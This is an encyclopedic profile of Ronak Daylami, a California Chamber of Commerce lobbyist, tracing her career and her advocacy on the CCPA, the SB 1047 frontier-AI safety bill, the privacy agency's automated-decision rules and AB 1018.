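# Ronak Daylami and her work on technology and privacy policy at the California Chamber of Commerce

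## Education, government service and appointment at CalChamber

Ronak Daylami is a lawyer who lobbies for the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), a business association. She has been its vice president for advocacy on privacy, cybersecurity and emerging technologies since October 2025. Her name appears often in the record of California's AI legislation because CalChamber made her its staff contact on the subject. She has written many of its notices on AI bills and worked on its campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Before becoming a lobbyist, she worked as a legislative employee for nearly ten years, most recently as head of staff for the committee that handles the Assembly's privacy bills. What she writes and signs for CalChamber represents its position and is not evidence of her private views.

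### CalChamber and the passage of a California bill

CalChamber describes itself as the largest broad-based business advocate to government in California. It is a not-for-profit that lobbies at the state and federal levels and sells employers products that help them comply with the law. Its staff lobbyists, called policy advocates, each cover a set of subjects. For example, one covers labor and workers' compensation, and another covers workplace safety, insurance and immigration.

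In 2024 CalChamber spent $5,376,949 lobbying state officials, the sixth-highest total in California according to Kimelman's *Lobbyists Spent More Than $500M in Sacramento Last Year*. All organisations together reported a record of roughly $540 million, though CalMatters (2025), the news site that compiled the figure, cautions that it counts some payments twice. CalChamber's total covers lobbying on all subjects, and the share spent on AI is unknown.

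California legislators introduce thousands of bills a year, and the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made* describes the process each must go through. The leaders of each house first assign a bill to one or more policy committees according to its subject. If it passes there, it goes to an appropriations committee, which estimates its cost. A bill that would cost more than a set threshold ($150,000 in the Assembly, as little as $50,000 in the Senate) generally goes onto the "suspense file". Twice a year, the committee rapidly announces its decisions on the hundreds of bills in this file. Any bill it holds back cannot advance that year, and the chair typically does not explain why it was held.

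The surviving bills need a simple majority on the floor, which is 41 of 80 votes in the Assembly or 21 of 40 in the Senate. They then go through the same stages in the other house. If the second house amends a bill, the first must vote on it again. The governor can sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but this almost never happens.

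A lobbyist can act at nearly all of these points. She can suggest a bill to a legislator, meet with members and their staff, write to a committee before a hearing, testify at the hearing, and urge the governor to sign or veto the bill. Letters to committees tend to arrive shortly before the vote. CalChamber's coalition letter *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), for example, is dated April 15 for a hearing on April 22. State agencies that write regulations also take comments, and the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) lists Daylami among those who appeared at its February 2025 hearing.

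CalMatters notes that California does not require lobbyists to disclose which officials they met or which bills each of them worked on. The evidence of Daylami's own part in the lobbying therefore comes from letters she signed, articles under her name, and hearings where she spoke.

### From state technology offices to the Legislature

Daylami studied political science at the University of California, Berkeley, with a minor in English. She earned her law degree at the University of California, Hastings College of the Law, where she was a senior articles editor of the *Constitutional Law Quarterly*. Her official CalChamber biography, *Ronak Daylami*, gives few dates before 2022, but it mentions who was governor during her first government jobs. She worked at the Office of the State Chief Information Officer under Arnold Schwarzenegger, who left office in January 2011, and at the California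 Department of Technology under his successor, Jerry Brown.

She then moved to the Legislature, where she was counsel to the Senate Judiciary Committee for nearly six years. Her work there included civil rights, corporate and securities law, access to the courts and tort liability (the law on who must pay for harm). She next became chief consultant to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If she held no other post in the Capitol, she would have spent about four years in that job.

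Committee consultants analyse bills and advise the committee's chair and members, and the chief consultant leads the staff. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *2017-2018 Legislative Summary* (2019) lists a small staff of Daylami, one other consultant and a secretary. In those two years the committee received 119 bills and heard 102, of which 57 became law. The bills ranged from internet neutrality and data breaches to the sale of cats and dogs, but artificial intelligence was not yet one of the summary's subject headings. The committee also oversaw the Department of Technology, where Daylami had worked.

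### The California Consumer Privacy Act

The most consequential bill of her time there was AB 375, which became the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). It began in 2017 as a narrower bill to restore in California the broadband privacy rules that Congress and the Trump administration had just eliminated. Legislators let it die that year under pressure from the technology lobby, according to KQED's *Special Interests Win as Lawmakers Cut Deals to Pull Initiatives Off*. CalChamber still lists stopping the 2017 version among its "major victories".

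The subject came back when Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, put about $3 million into qualifying a privacy initiative for the November 2018 ballot. Technology companies feared that voters would approve it, after which amending it would require a two-thirds vote in both houses. Rules that the Legislature had adopted in 2014 let Mactaggart withdraw the initiative until June 28, 2018, and he offered to do so if the governor had signed an acceptable privacy bill by then.

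Two Democrats, Senator Bob Hertzberg and Assemblymember Ed Chau, chair of Daylami's committee, negotiated that bill. They started from the text of the initiative and asked companies what they would change, what they could accept and what would make them leave the negotiations. Mactaggart and his attorney marked up the drafts that came back from the Legislature, but Mactaggart did not bargain with the companies directly. The bill gained a reputation for haste because it was in print only briefly before the vote. Hertzberg said the drafting had taken months, according to *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

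The hardest point was who could sue. The initiative would have let people claim $1,000 for each violation. The final bill let them sue only over data breaches and left the rest to the state's attorney general to enforce. According to an analysis Daylami later wrote for the committee, the bill also gave consumers some rights that the initiative lacked, including a right to have their data deleted and a rule that companies must get consent before selling minors' data. For businesses, it dropped a whistleblower provision and added a right to ask the attorney general for guidance.

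Mactaggart's ally Mary Stone Ross, who had written the initiative's first draft, thought the exchange was unfair. She opposed withdrawing the initiative, but her two partners outvoted her. She told IAPP that the initiative had treated sharing data for commercial purposes as a sale, while AB 375 covered only sales in the ordinary sense and so missed much of what companies do.

On June 26 the bill came before the Senate Judiciary Committee, where Daylami had once been counsel. According to Bollag (2018), in *California lawmakers advance last-minute data privacy bill*, CalChamber's lobbyist at the time, Sarah Boot, called the bill "deeply flawed" and the initiative "even worse". Chau said he disliked the rushed process but defended the bill's protections. Both houses passed it unanimously, and Brown signed it on the day of the deadline.

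Daylami advised Chau, according to her present employer, CalChamber, which wrote when announcing her hiring that she "provided counsel" to him during the negotiations and passage of the act. Press accounts from 2018 credit Hertzberg, Chau and Mactaggart and do not mention her, which is usual for committee staff. CalChamber does not call her the law's author, and it would be wrong to do so.

Daylami prepared the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *AB 25 (Chau)* (2019) for a hearing on April 23, 2019. According to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*, legislators receive an analysis before each hearing that describes the bill's intended effect on current law and typically lists the bill's supporters and opponents. With AB 25, Chau tried to settle whether the word "consumer" in the CCPA included a company's own employees. Businesses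 feared that it did, and that an employee accused of harassment could demand the deletion of the complaints.

Most of the nine pages explain the bill, but Daylami also questioned its drafting. The exemption covered job applicants, employees, contractors and "agents" of a business. She asked why an agent would not already count as a contractor, and suggested that Chau delete or define the word. Californians for Consumer Privacy, an advocacy group, had made much the same objection and called the word a loophole. She also asked whether an exemption for former employees' files should have an end date.

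CalChamber was a registered supporter of the bill and one of four organisations that Chau said had discussed the wording with him. Three years before CalChamber hired her, therefore, Daylami was analysing bills on which it had a position.

### Nielsen Merksamer and CalChamber

Sometime between that hearing and March 2022, she left the Legislature for Nielsen Merksamer, a law firm that specialises in politics and government. According to the firm's own description in Chambers' *Nielsen Merksamer Parrinello Gross & Leoni LLP*, it has 21 lawyers, represents businesses, trade associations, unions and public agencies, and both gives legal advice and lobbies the Legislature. Daylami was senior counsel in its government law section, where she worked on privacy, consumer protection, the regulation of business practices and legislative procedure.

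She joined CalChamber in March 2022 and now lobbies the committee she once staffed. It is hard to judge how much her old contacts there help her, but most of the members have changed. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2025 Legislative Bill Summary* (2025) lists only one of the ten members from the end of the 2017–18 session, Jacqui Irwin, and none of the staff from that time. Her knowledge of the CCPA and of how the committee works has probably remained more useful than her contacts.

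CalChamber hired Daylami as a privacy specialist, and its announcement did not mention AI. Her early articles fit that description. Her CalChamber author page, *Ronak Daylami*, lists eleven posts. The oldest attacks AB 1651, a bill on workplace technology that CalChamber labelled a "job killer", and the second is about cameras in cars. The third calls for a single federal framework for AI in place of differing state rules. Most of the later posts are about AI, and six of the eleven have AI in the headline.

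An earlier version of CalChamber's biography of her, also titled *Ronak Daylami*, describes her as a policy advocate for privacy, cybersecurity and emerging technologies. She covers the same subjects now, so her October 2025 promotion raised her rank without adding to her field. CalChamber promoted two other policy advocates at the same time and credited all three with key roles in a successful legislative year.

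CalChamber's promotion notice (2025) is also its only known account of how she came to work on AI. The notice states that she started with privacy and that her work "quickly" grew to include cybersecurity, emerging technologies and AI regulation, but it gives no reason for the change. The most likely reason is that the subjects overlap. CalChamber's privacy page lists Daylami as the staff contact and includes its AI policy, which is that rules should depend on risk and should not regulate the technology itself. The Legislature groups the subjects in much the same way. Her old committee, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, gave AI its own heading in its *2023 Legislative Bill Summary* (2023). A privacy lobbyist would have dealt with AI bills whether or not anyone had decided to assign her the subject.

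In December 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom named Daylami to the new California Innovation Council, a group of outside experts meant to help the state develop its technology policy. The council has four working groups, on children's online safety, technology fraud, government services, and the economy and workforce, according to *Governor Newsom launches new initiatives to partner with tech policy experts* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). She sits on the economy and workforce group, which the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development co-leads with the state's labor agency.

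The group has eight members, including the former US senator Laphonza Butler, the Brookings Institution researcher Molly Kinder, and Angie Wei, who once ran legislative affairs for Newsom. Judging by the affiliations on the governor's list, Daylami is the only person on the whole council from a business association. Her membership gives CalChamber a voice in the administration's discussions of AI and work, though the announcement gave the council no power to make rules.

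The council held its first meeting in San Francisco around the time of the launch. It appears to have published no report or recommendations since. Daylami seems to hold the same post. CalChamber still listed her as vice president for the same three subjects in late August 2026, and no later news suggests that she has moved.

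## The campaign against SB 1047

SB 1047 was a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, meant to reduce the risk of a catastrophe caused by the most powerful AI models. Both houses passed it in August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Daylami testified against it twice for CalChamber and signed two coalition letters, one of them a veto request.

### What the bill required

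The final text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", which it defined as models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Wiener told legislators in June that, as far as he knew, no model that large existed yet. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) also came under the bill if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

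The bill targeted "critical harms", including the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties. Two other kinds of harm counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and acts by a largely unsupervised model that would be serious crimes if a person committed them. The bill also covered other harms of comparable gravity.

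Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, and had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

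The bill also required cloud companies to record the identity of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to cut off the customer's access. Only the attorney general could sue developers and cloud companies for breaking these rules.

### How the text changed

Wiener amended the bill many times. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between June 5 and August 22 alone. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), describes the March 20 version, the first on which Daylami testified.

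| Provision | March 20 version | Version sent to the governor |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing cost |
| Main duty before training | Certify a "positive safety determination" or accept extra duties | Write and follow a safety protocol; take reasonable care |
| Signed statements | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |
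| Shutdown | Required for covered models without a safety determination | Required only for models the developer controls |
| Maximum penalties | 10%, then 30%, of development cost excluding labor | 10%, then 30%, of the computing cost of training |
| Cloud customers | Assess whether they intend to "deploy" a covered model | Assess whether they intend to "train" one |
| State body | Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | Board of Frontier Models, independent of that department |

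A positive safety determination was a finding that the developer could reasonably rule out that its model had, or came close to having, a "hazardous capability". In April Wiener replaced it with a similar test called a "limited duty exemption". In June the Assembly's privacy committee had him remove the exemption and give every developer of a covered model the same list of duties.

### Daylami's testimony and letters

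Daylami first spoke on the bill on April 2, before the Senate committee she had once advised, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). She said she was "respectfully in opposition", thanked Wiener and his staff, and said CalChamber shared the goal of safe AI. She objected mainly that terms such as "hazardous capability" were too vague for companies to work with. The committee's chair, Thomas Umberg, said he had received only two letters against the bill but a "bazillion" phone calls. The committee passed the bill with eight votes in favor and none against.

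CalChamber summarised its letter to legislators in *CalChamber-Opposed AI Regulation Bill Passes Judiciary Committee*, which names Daylami as the staff contact. On May 8 she signed a longer letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee for CalChamber and nine other organisations, including TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association. The coalition said the new "limited duty exemption" was largely a change of name. It also asked the Legislature to wait for the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to finish its work on AI safety.

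Daylami was in "strong opposition" by June 18, when she appeared before the Assembly's privacy committee, whose staff she used to lead. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), she also credits the committee with the most substantial changes to the bill so far, but says they made it simpler while doing very little about CalChamber's fundamental concerns.

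Her language had hardened, but CalChamber's formal position had not changed. It had already taken an "oppose" position in its May letter, with no offer to drop the opposition in return for amendments. CalChamber's next witness and its August alert to legislators also used the stronger wording, so the organisation probably chose it. TechNet and several other allies were still "respectfully opposed" in June.

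Daylami did not testify at the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 2. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) shows that Laura Bennett, of the firm California Advisors, spoke for CalChamber instead.

In August CalChamber publicised other opponents of the bill in an unsigned article, *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill*. They included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and researchers at several universities. The article still said that the bill required a positive safety determination, a term Wiener had dropped in April.

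Later that month CalChamber and its allies sent legislators a *Floor Alert*, a short appeal before a floor vote. It also had no named author. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the online reference article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. On September 6 Daylami signed CalChamber's *Request for Veto* (2024) on behalf of 14 organisations. Much of it repeats the floor alert word for word.

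### Liability for what others do with a model

Daylami's most persistent objection was that developers would have to answer for other people's misuse of their models. In April she said the bill would hold developers responsible even when someone "jailbreaks" a model by getting around its safeguards. CalChamber thought liability should fall on the user who intended the harm.

Wiener replied that he had rejected strict liability, under which a developer would pay for harm even if it had acted reasonably. He had also refused to let private parties sue under the bill. He said anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer under existing tort law, so the bill's liability was "dramatically narrower".

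He was right about the comparison, but the bill would have added to existing liability, not replaced it. When Assemblymember Joe Patterson asked whether the bill would stop other lawsuits, Wiener said it would not. Wiener also told the committee that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. But the final text allowed penalties when a violation caused any death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, and it let the attorney general seek a court order without waiting for harm.

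CalChamber's best-known argument on this point was a comparison with engines. Bennett made it on July 2, and it appeared again in the floor alert and in the letter Daylami signed. It likened the bill to a law requiring the maker of a powerful engine to guarantee that nobody will ever use it to build a dangerous car. If somebody did, the maker would be automatically liable, even if the engine was sound. The later versions changed Bennett's "certify" to "guarantee", which fits the removal of the perjury clause in between.

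Most of the comparison does not fit the bill's final text. The bill required "reasonable care" rather than a guarantee, and the attorney general would have had to prove a violation to hold a developer liable. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed that protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Wiener replied to Bennett that makers of cars and planes already have to design for safety, which reduces the risk of misuse without guaranteeing that it will never happen.

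The comparison is fairer for products that other people build. If a customer fine-tuned a covered model using less than 3 × 10^25 operations, the result would still have counted as a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that it posed no unreasonable risk. Above that threshold (and a cost of $10 million), the customer would have become the developer of a new covered model. The veto request gives the example of a third party that fine-tunes a model on weapons data its developer never used. The coalition asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if its developer could not rule this out. "Unreasonable risk" implies that some risk was acceptable, but developers would have had to wait for the courts to decide how much.

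CalChamber also called the penalties harsh. The early maximums were 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for a later one, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million. The final bill counted only the cost of computing. Its threshold for covering a newly trained model was $100 million in computing costs, so the smallest such model would still have faced maximums of about $10 million and $30 million. For a $1 billion training run, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

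Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and took no position on the bill, estimated at the June hearing that safety testing costs between hundreds of thousands of dollars and the single-digit millions, and takes less than ten weeks. So for a $100 million model, the most expensive testing would have cost a little less than the maximum first penalty, and the cheapest a small fraction of it.

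The two sums are not quite comparable, because a developer would pay for testing every time but would pay a penalty only if it broke the law and caused harm or an imminent threat. Painter's figure also left out the costs of audits and security. But the attorney general could seek damages as well as penalties, and after a disaster on the scale the bill described, the damages could have reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

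### Federal rules and the risk that developers would leave

Daylami told the Senate committee in April that AI needed consistent national rules. Wiener agreed that a federal law would be better but did not expect one. He said that opponents of his 2018 net neutrality law had also told him to leave the matter to Congress, and that six years later Congress had still done nothing. He accepted that Congress could override SB 1047 at any time.

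In June Daylami answered that the federal government was acting even if Congress was not. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, asked which federal rules were enforceable. Daylami said CalChamber wanted to see what the federal work produced before deciding whether to build on it. She said it was too early to say anything about enforcement "on behalf of my members". Bauer-Kahan also thought the European Union's AI Act demanded more than SB 1047 did. Daylami had heard that the bill went further in some respects, but she could not vouch for that and said CalChamber had not had time to compare the two.

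In its veto request, the coalition expanded its argument about federal action, citing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the safety commitments that companies had made to the White House, and new guidance from NIST's AI Safety Institute. But the commitments and the guidance were voluntary, and Wiener had already pointed out that an executive order lacks the force of an act of Congress. The coalition also urged Newsom not to act out of worry about the coming presidential election, since California could still legislate the next year. Wiener introduced another frontier-model bill, SB 53, in 2025.

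Asked in June what would happen if the bill slowed AI development, Daylami said companies might choose "states next door" without such rules. Wiener called this "a little bit of a red herring", saying the law would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it built its models. The final text does not state this explicitly, and its definitions of "developer" and "person" do not refer to location, so his answer relied on the general reach of state law.

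If he was right, moving to Nevada would not have helped a developer unless it also gave up its California customers. The coalition's broader claim, that investors would have seen the state as hostile, could still have been true. Wiener noted in July that people had also predicted companies would leave over California's data privacy law, the CCPA, and that the companies had stayed.

### Size, shutdown and open-source models

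In the May letter, Daylami and her allies argued that size is a poor measure of risk. They wrote that a small model built for harm could be more dangerous than a large one developed responsibly, and that a threshold based on a fixed number of operations would be out of date within a year. Jess Meyers of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had warned in April that falling computing costs would soon bring start-ups under the bill.

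The $100 million minimum, which Wiener had added by June, largely resolved the objection about start-ups, because the bill would stop applying to training with 10^26 operations once it cost less than that. But it strengthened the coalition's other objection, since the bill would no longer cover a dangerous model that was cheap to train, however capable it was. From 2027 a state agency could have revised the number of operations, but not the $100 million, which would have risen only with inflation. Daylami had objected to an earlier form of that power in June, so CalChamber opposed both a fixed threshold and a state body that could change it.

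Her objections to the shutdown rule became much weaker as the bill changed. CalChamber had argued in April that the rule would discourage open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, because their developers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. The committee amendments in June limited the rule to models the developer controls. Daylami acknowledged that the amendments clarified the rule's scope, but said a developer might still have to shut down harmless uses of a model. The final text did require a full shutdown to cover everything under the developer's control, although the developer had to consider whether that would disrupt critical infrastructure.

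Daylami told the committee in June that the larger problem for open-source developers was liability. They would not have had to shut down copies they no longer held, but before releasing a model they would still have had to consider what others might turn it into. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified alongside Bennett in July, predicted that within a year everyone would be using open-source models from abroad, probably from China. Wiener replied that Meta, the largest open-source developer he knew of, had already promised to do the kind of testing the bill required.

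### The amendments and the veto

The final bill no longer contained the positive safety determination, the perjury clause or the attorney general's express power to seek a model's deletion, all of which Daylami or CalChamber had criticised. CalChamber had also complained that the definition of a safety incident relied on "unsafe" behavior without defining it, and the final definition does not use the word. The bill kept the duties concerning derivatives, the checks on cloud customers and the thresholds based on computing. The coalition told Newsom that the amendments had made only marginal changes. It overstated this in places, for example by still quoting the old wording on customers who intend to "deploy" a covered model.

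CalChamber may have added to the pressure for amendments, but none can be traced to it alone, because others also wanted changes. At the April hearing Umberg, who supported the bill, pressed Wiener to replace the undefined "reasonable cause" standard for lawsuits, make the thresholds more flexible and consider punitive damages. The next version dealt with all three, and Daylami's coalition complained that the punitive damages made the bill worse. Wiener credited the open-source community with the change to the shutdown rule.

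Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) comes closest to CalChamber's position on model size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". Daylami had made a similar point in June, saying that the shutdown rule was not based on risk.

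He disagreed with her on state action. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public. He did not mention developer liability, open-source models or the shutdown rule, which had taken up much of her testimony.

The overlap is weak evidence that Daylami or CalChamber persuaded Newsom. Li, Lofgren and a large group of researchers had publicly opposed the bill, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had sent its own lobbyist to the July hearing. Newsom had also shown doubts before he received the coalition's veto request, a letter that quoted his warning against over-regulation at a Berkeley symposium earlier in the year.

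## Opposition to rules on automated decisions

SB 1047 would have applied to a handful of AI developers. Rules on automated decisions affect many more of CalChamber's members, because employers, landlords and lenders use the software these rules cover. An automated decision system (ADS) makes or helps make decisions about people, typically by reducing information about them to a score, a ranking or a recommendation. California's privacy agency uses the term automated decision-making technology (ADMT) instead.

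Staffing agencies, for example, use these systems to find candidates. In an April 2025 letter, CalChamber said that the software picks out résumés, sometimes thousands, that match a job description, and that job boards may rank candidates with a numerical score. A recruiter then compares the candidates and chooses. The recruiter may never see a candidate whom the software ranks low, and that candidate may not know that software was involved.

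Automated decision systems are spreading in employment, housing, education and health care, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) notes major concerns about their transparency and fairness. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) and the Legislature tried to regulate them at the same time. Proposition 24, the 2020 measure that created the CPPA, directed it to write rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had been proposing bills on the subject since 2023. Daylami opposed both efforts on CalChamber's behalf.

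### The privacy agency's rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency began formal rulemaking in November 2024. Its draft required businesses to notify people before using automated decision-making technology to make significant decisions about them and, with some exceptions, to let them opt out. The draft also let people ask how a business had used the technology on them. It required businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, report on those assessments to the agency every year, and undergo cybersecurity audits.

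The draft covered technology that replaced a human decision or "substantially" facilitated one. It also let people opt out of some targeted advertising and of having their data used to train ADMT. Speakers in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2025) said the agency had estimated that the whole package would cost California businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of $1 billion a year over the first decade.

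Daylami spoke remotely at that hearing on February 19, 2025, the last day for public comment. She told the agency that voters had given it "very specific and narrow authority" over access and opt-out rights, and that the draft exceeded that authority by regulating AI generally.

She disputed how far the agency's authority over ADMT extended, but did not deny that it had some. Proposition 24 calls for rules on opting out of the technology and on giving people "meaningful information about the logic" behind its decisions. Sarah Gagan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told the hearing that this made the agency's authority clear. Daylami's most specific example was advertising. The CCPA already let people opt out of ads based on their activity across different companies' sites. The draft added an opt-out from ads that a company targets using its own data, which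 she said effectively rewrote the law.

Daylami also called the rules "insufficiently risk based" and out of line with privacy frameworks elsewhere. CalChamber had made a similar argument about AI models in 2024. Her only example was cybersecurity, where she said audits would at some point take more resources than protecting against attacks. Keir Lamont of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, made the argument about risk in more detail, warning that the draft's wording on "access to" services could cover trip-planning software and the management of internet traffic, which make no important decisions about anyone.

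Daylami spent much of her three minutes on how the agency had treated its critics. By her account, it had amended the draft in public only once, in March 2024, and then made no substantive changes in the eight months before formal rulemaking. She asked it to reconsider the draft altogether and not to "get ahead of the legislature and governor" on AI. CalChamber had also suggested edits, so it was willing to negotiate over the existing text even while asking for a new draft.

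Earlier in the hearing, Tim Newman of TechEquity, a nonprofit that works on economic inequality caused by the technology industry, had responded to arguments that businesses had been making for months. He called these arguments part of a "larger effort to block common sense frameworks" for privacy. He said the agency was fulfilling its mandate and should treat workers and renters as key stakeholders.

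Newman did not discuss the limits of Proposition 24, but he pointed out that business groups were taking their cost figures from the agency's economic assessment, which had found that the draft struck a "good balance" between privacy and the needs of the technology sector. Several other speakers predicted that businesses would challenge the rules in court, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech industry clashes with California Privacy Agency over AI, data rules* (2025).

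On the day of the hearing, 18 legislators also sent the agency a letter on official letterhead, criticising it and asking it to redo its AI rules. A state lawmaker said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency’s AI Rule* (2025) that CalChamber had drafted the letter. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, the lead signer, confirmed that industry had been involved, while CalChamber declined to say whether it had played a role. There is no evidence that Daylami wrote the letter. If the lawmaker is right, the letter was weaker evidence of independent concern in the Legislature than it appeared, although the 18 members chose to sign it.

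The agency's board adopted the rules in July 2025 after narrowing them considerably. The final definition of ADMT covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The board also dropped the opt-outs for behavioral advertising and for training ADMT. It kept the notices, opt-outs and access rights for significant decisions, along with the risk assessments and cybersecurity audits.

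Daylami had therefore got the change she wanted on advertising, though many other business groups had asked for it too. But in a letter she signed on August 13, CalChamber and its allies called the rules "still overly broad" and argued again that the agency had exceeded its authority.

### AB 1018

That letter was mainly about AB 1018, Bauer-Kahan's 2025 bill on automated decisions. The bill applied to government agencies as well as businesses, and covered "consequential decisions" in fields including employment, education, housing, health care and financial services. It set separate duties for developers, who make the systems, and deployers, who use them.

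The April 2025 version required developers to evaluate their systems' performance and share the results with deployers. Deployers had to notify people before a decision and let them opt out, then explain the decision afterwards and allow people to correct their data and appeal. Independent auditors would check developers' compliance and assess the systems of deployers whose decisions affected at least 6,000 people over three years. Penalties could reach $25,000 per violation.

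CalMatters reported that Bauer-Kahan wanted people to know when software was helping to decide whether they got an apartment, a school place or a job, or were promoted or fired. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) lists the Service Employees International Union California and TechEquity Action as the bill's sponsors.

Daylami signed both 2025 coalition letters, in April for 13 organisations and in August for 23, including CalChamber each time. TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which had joined her in opposing SB 1047, signed both letters, as did insurance groups and the College Board. By August the coalition also included staffing agencies, building contractors and the Society for Human Resource Management.

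#### The coalition's objections

In its letters, the coalition argued that human decisions may be at least as biased as automated ones, and that human bias is harder to detect. It said that if the bill made software too risky to use, small businesses would return to human judgment and discrimination would not fall. It added that discrimination law already applied to software, and CalChamber had offered in 2024 to sponsor a bill to make that explicit.

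This is a reasonable argument against discouraging the use of software, but not against notices. A job applicant who does not know that software ranked her will find it hard to challenge the result under discrimination law.

Daylami and her allies wanted the bill to cover only high-risk systems that "fully replace human decision-making". They thought words such as "facilitate" and "assist" would extend it to appointment calendars, hospital call routing and climate models. Some of these examples were weak. An ordinary calendar does not issue a simplified output such as a score, and the bill covered only processes based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that did. Their own limit would also have excluded much of the hiring software they described, because a recruiter makes the final choice even when a ranking determines which candidates the recruiter sees.

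The coalition's objection to the notices was more practical. It argued that a staffing agency that searches the internet for candidates cannot warn them beforehand without contacting everyone it might find, including people not looking for work. Afterwards, the agency might have to send thousands of personal explanations to people it had not selected. The coalition suggested general notices, for instance on a staffing agency's website.

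The coalition made a similar argument about opt-outs. A factory might use cameras to stop workers without helmets from entering a dangerous area, and letting those workers opt out would defeat the purpose. The coalition also warned that if some groups opted out more often than others, systems that learn continuously would have less representative data and could become more biased. Bauer-Kahan removed the opt-out in July. The coalition acknowledged this in its August letter but kept a passage from April objecting to the opt-out.

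The coalition objected that the bill defined "disparate impact" more loosely than employment law does. California's standard jury instructions refer to a disproportionate *adverse* effect on a protected group. The bill's definition, still in place a year later, required only a "differential effect", so a system could fail the bill's test without breaking discrimination law. By July 2025, Bauer-Kahan had specified that the definition was for internal compliance and did not change civil rights law. The coalition replied that the assessments would still mislead businesses.

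In the letters, Daylami and her allies also opposed outside audits, because hardly any firms could perform them and auditors would see trade secrets. They wanted an exemption for businesses with 100 employees or fewer. They thought $25,000 was too much for a violation that harmed nobody, especially since the bill did not make clear what counted as a single violation. They wrote that fines under the CCPA were at most $2,500, or $7,500 for an intentional violation.

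The coalition also asked the Legislature to protect businesses from conflicting rules. It wanted AB 1018 to override local rules on impact assessments and to stop state agencies from "stepping on the Legislature and Governor's authority". It was worried about the CPPA and about the state's Civil Rights Council, whose rules on automated systems in employment were due to take effect in October 2025.

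In 2024, CalChamber asked the Legislature to wait for federal guidance on AI. In February 2025, Daylami asked the CPPA to leave AI to the Legislature. CalChamber then opposed the Legislature's own bill. These positions are compatible, since a group can want legislators to decide and still oppose what they propose, but each, if successful, would have delayed new rules.

#### The amendments and the outcome

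The Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50 votes to 16 in June 2025, and two Senate committees approved it that summer. In September Bauer-Kahan postponed it to 2026 to allow more time for talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents. She revived it in August 2026 in a much narrower form.

| Provision | April 2025 | July 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to opt out | Yes | Removed | Removed |
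| Notice before a decision | To each person affected | Automatic reply allowed | General notice on a website also allowed |
| Explanation and appeal afterwards | For every covered decision | For every covered decision | Only for adverse outcomes |
| Outside audits | Developers and larger deployers | Mainly developers, with a five-year delay | Removed |

The August 2026 amendments also removed the impact assessments and gave deployers 30 days instead of five to send certain notices, according to OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026). Developers would now mainly have to give deployers instructions and technical information. OCBC, an Orange County business group, called the changes "meaningful improvements" but remained opposed because the bill would still add a layer of state rules and legal risk.

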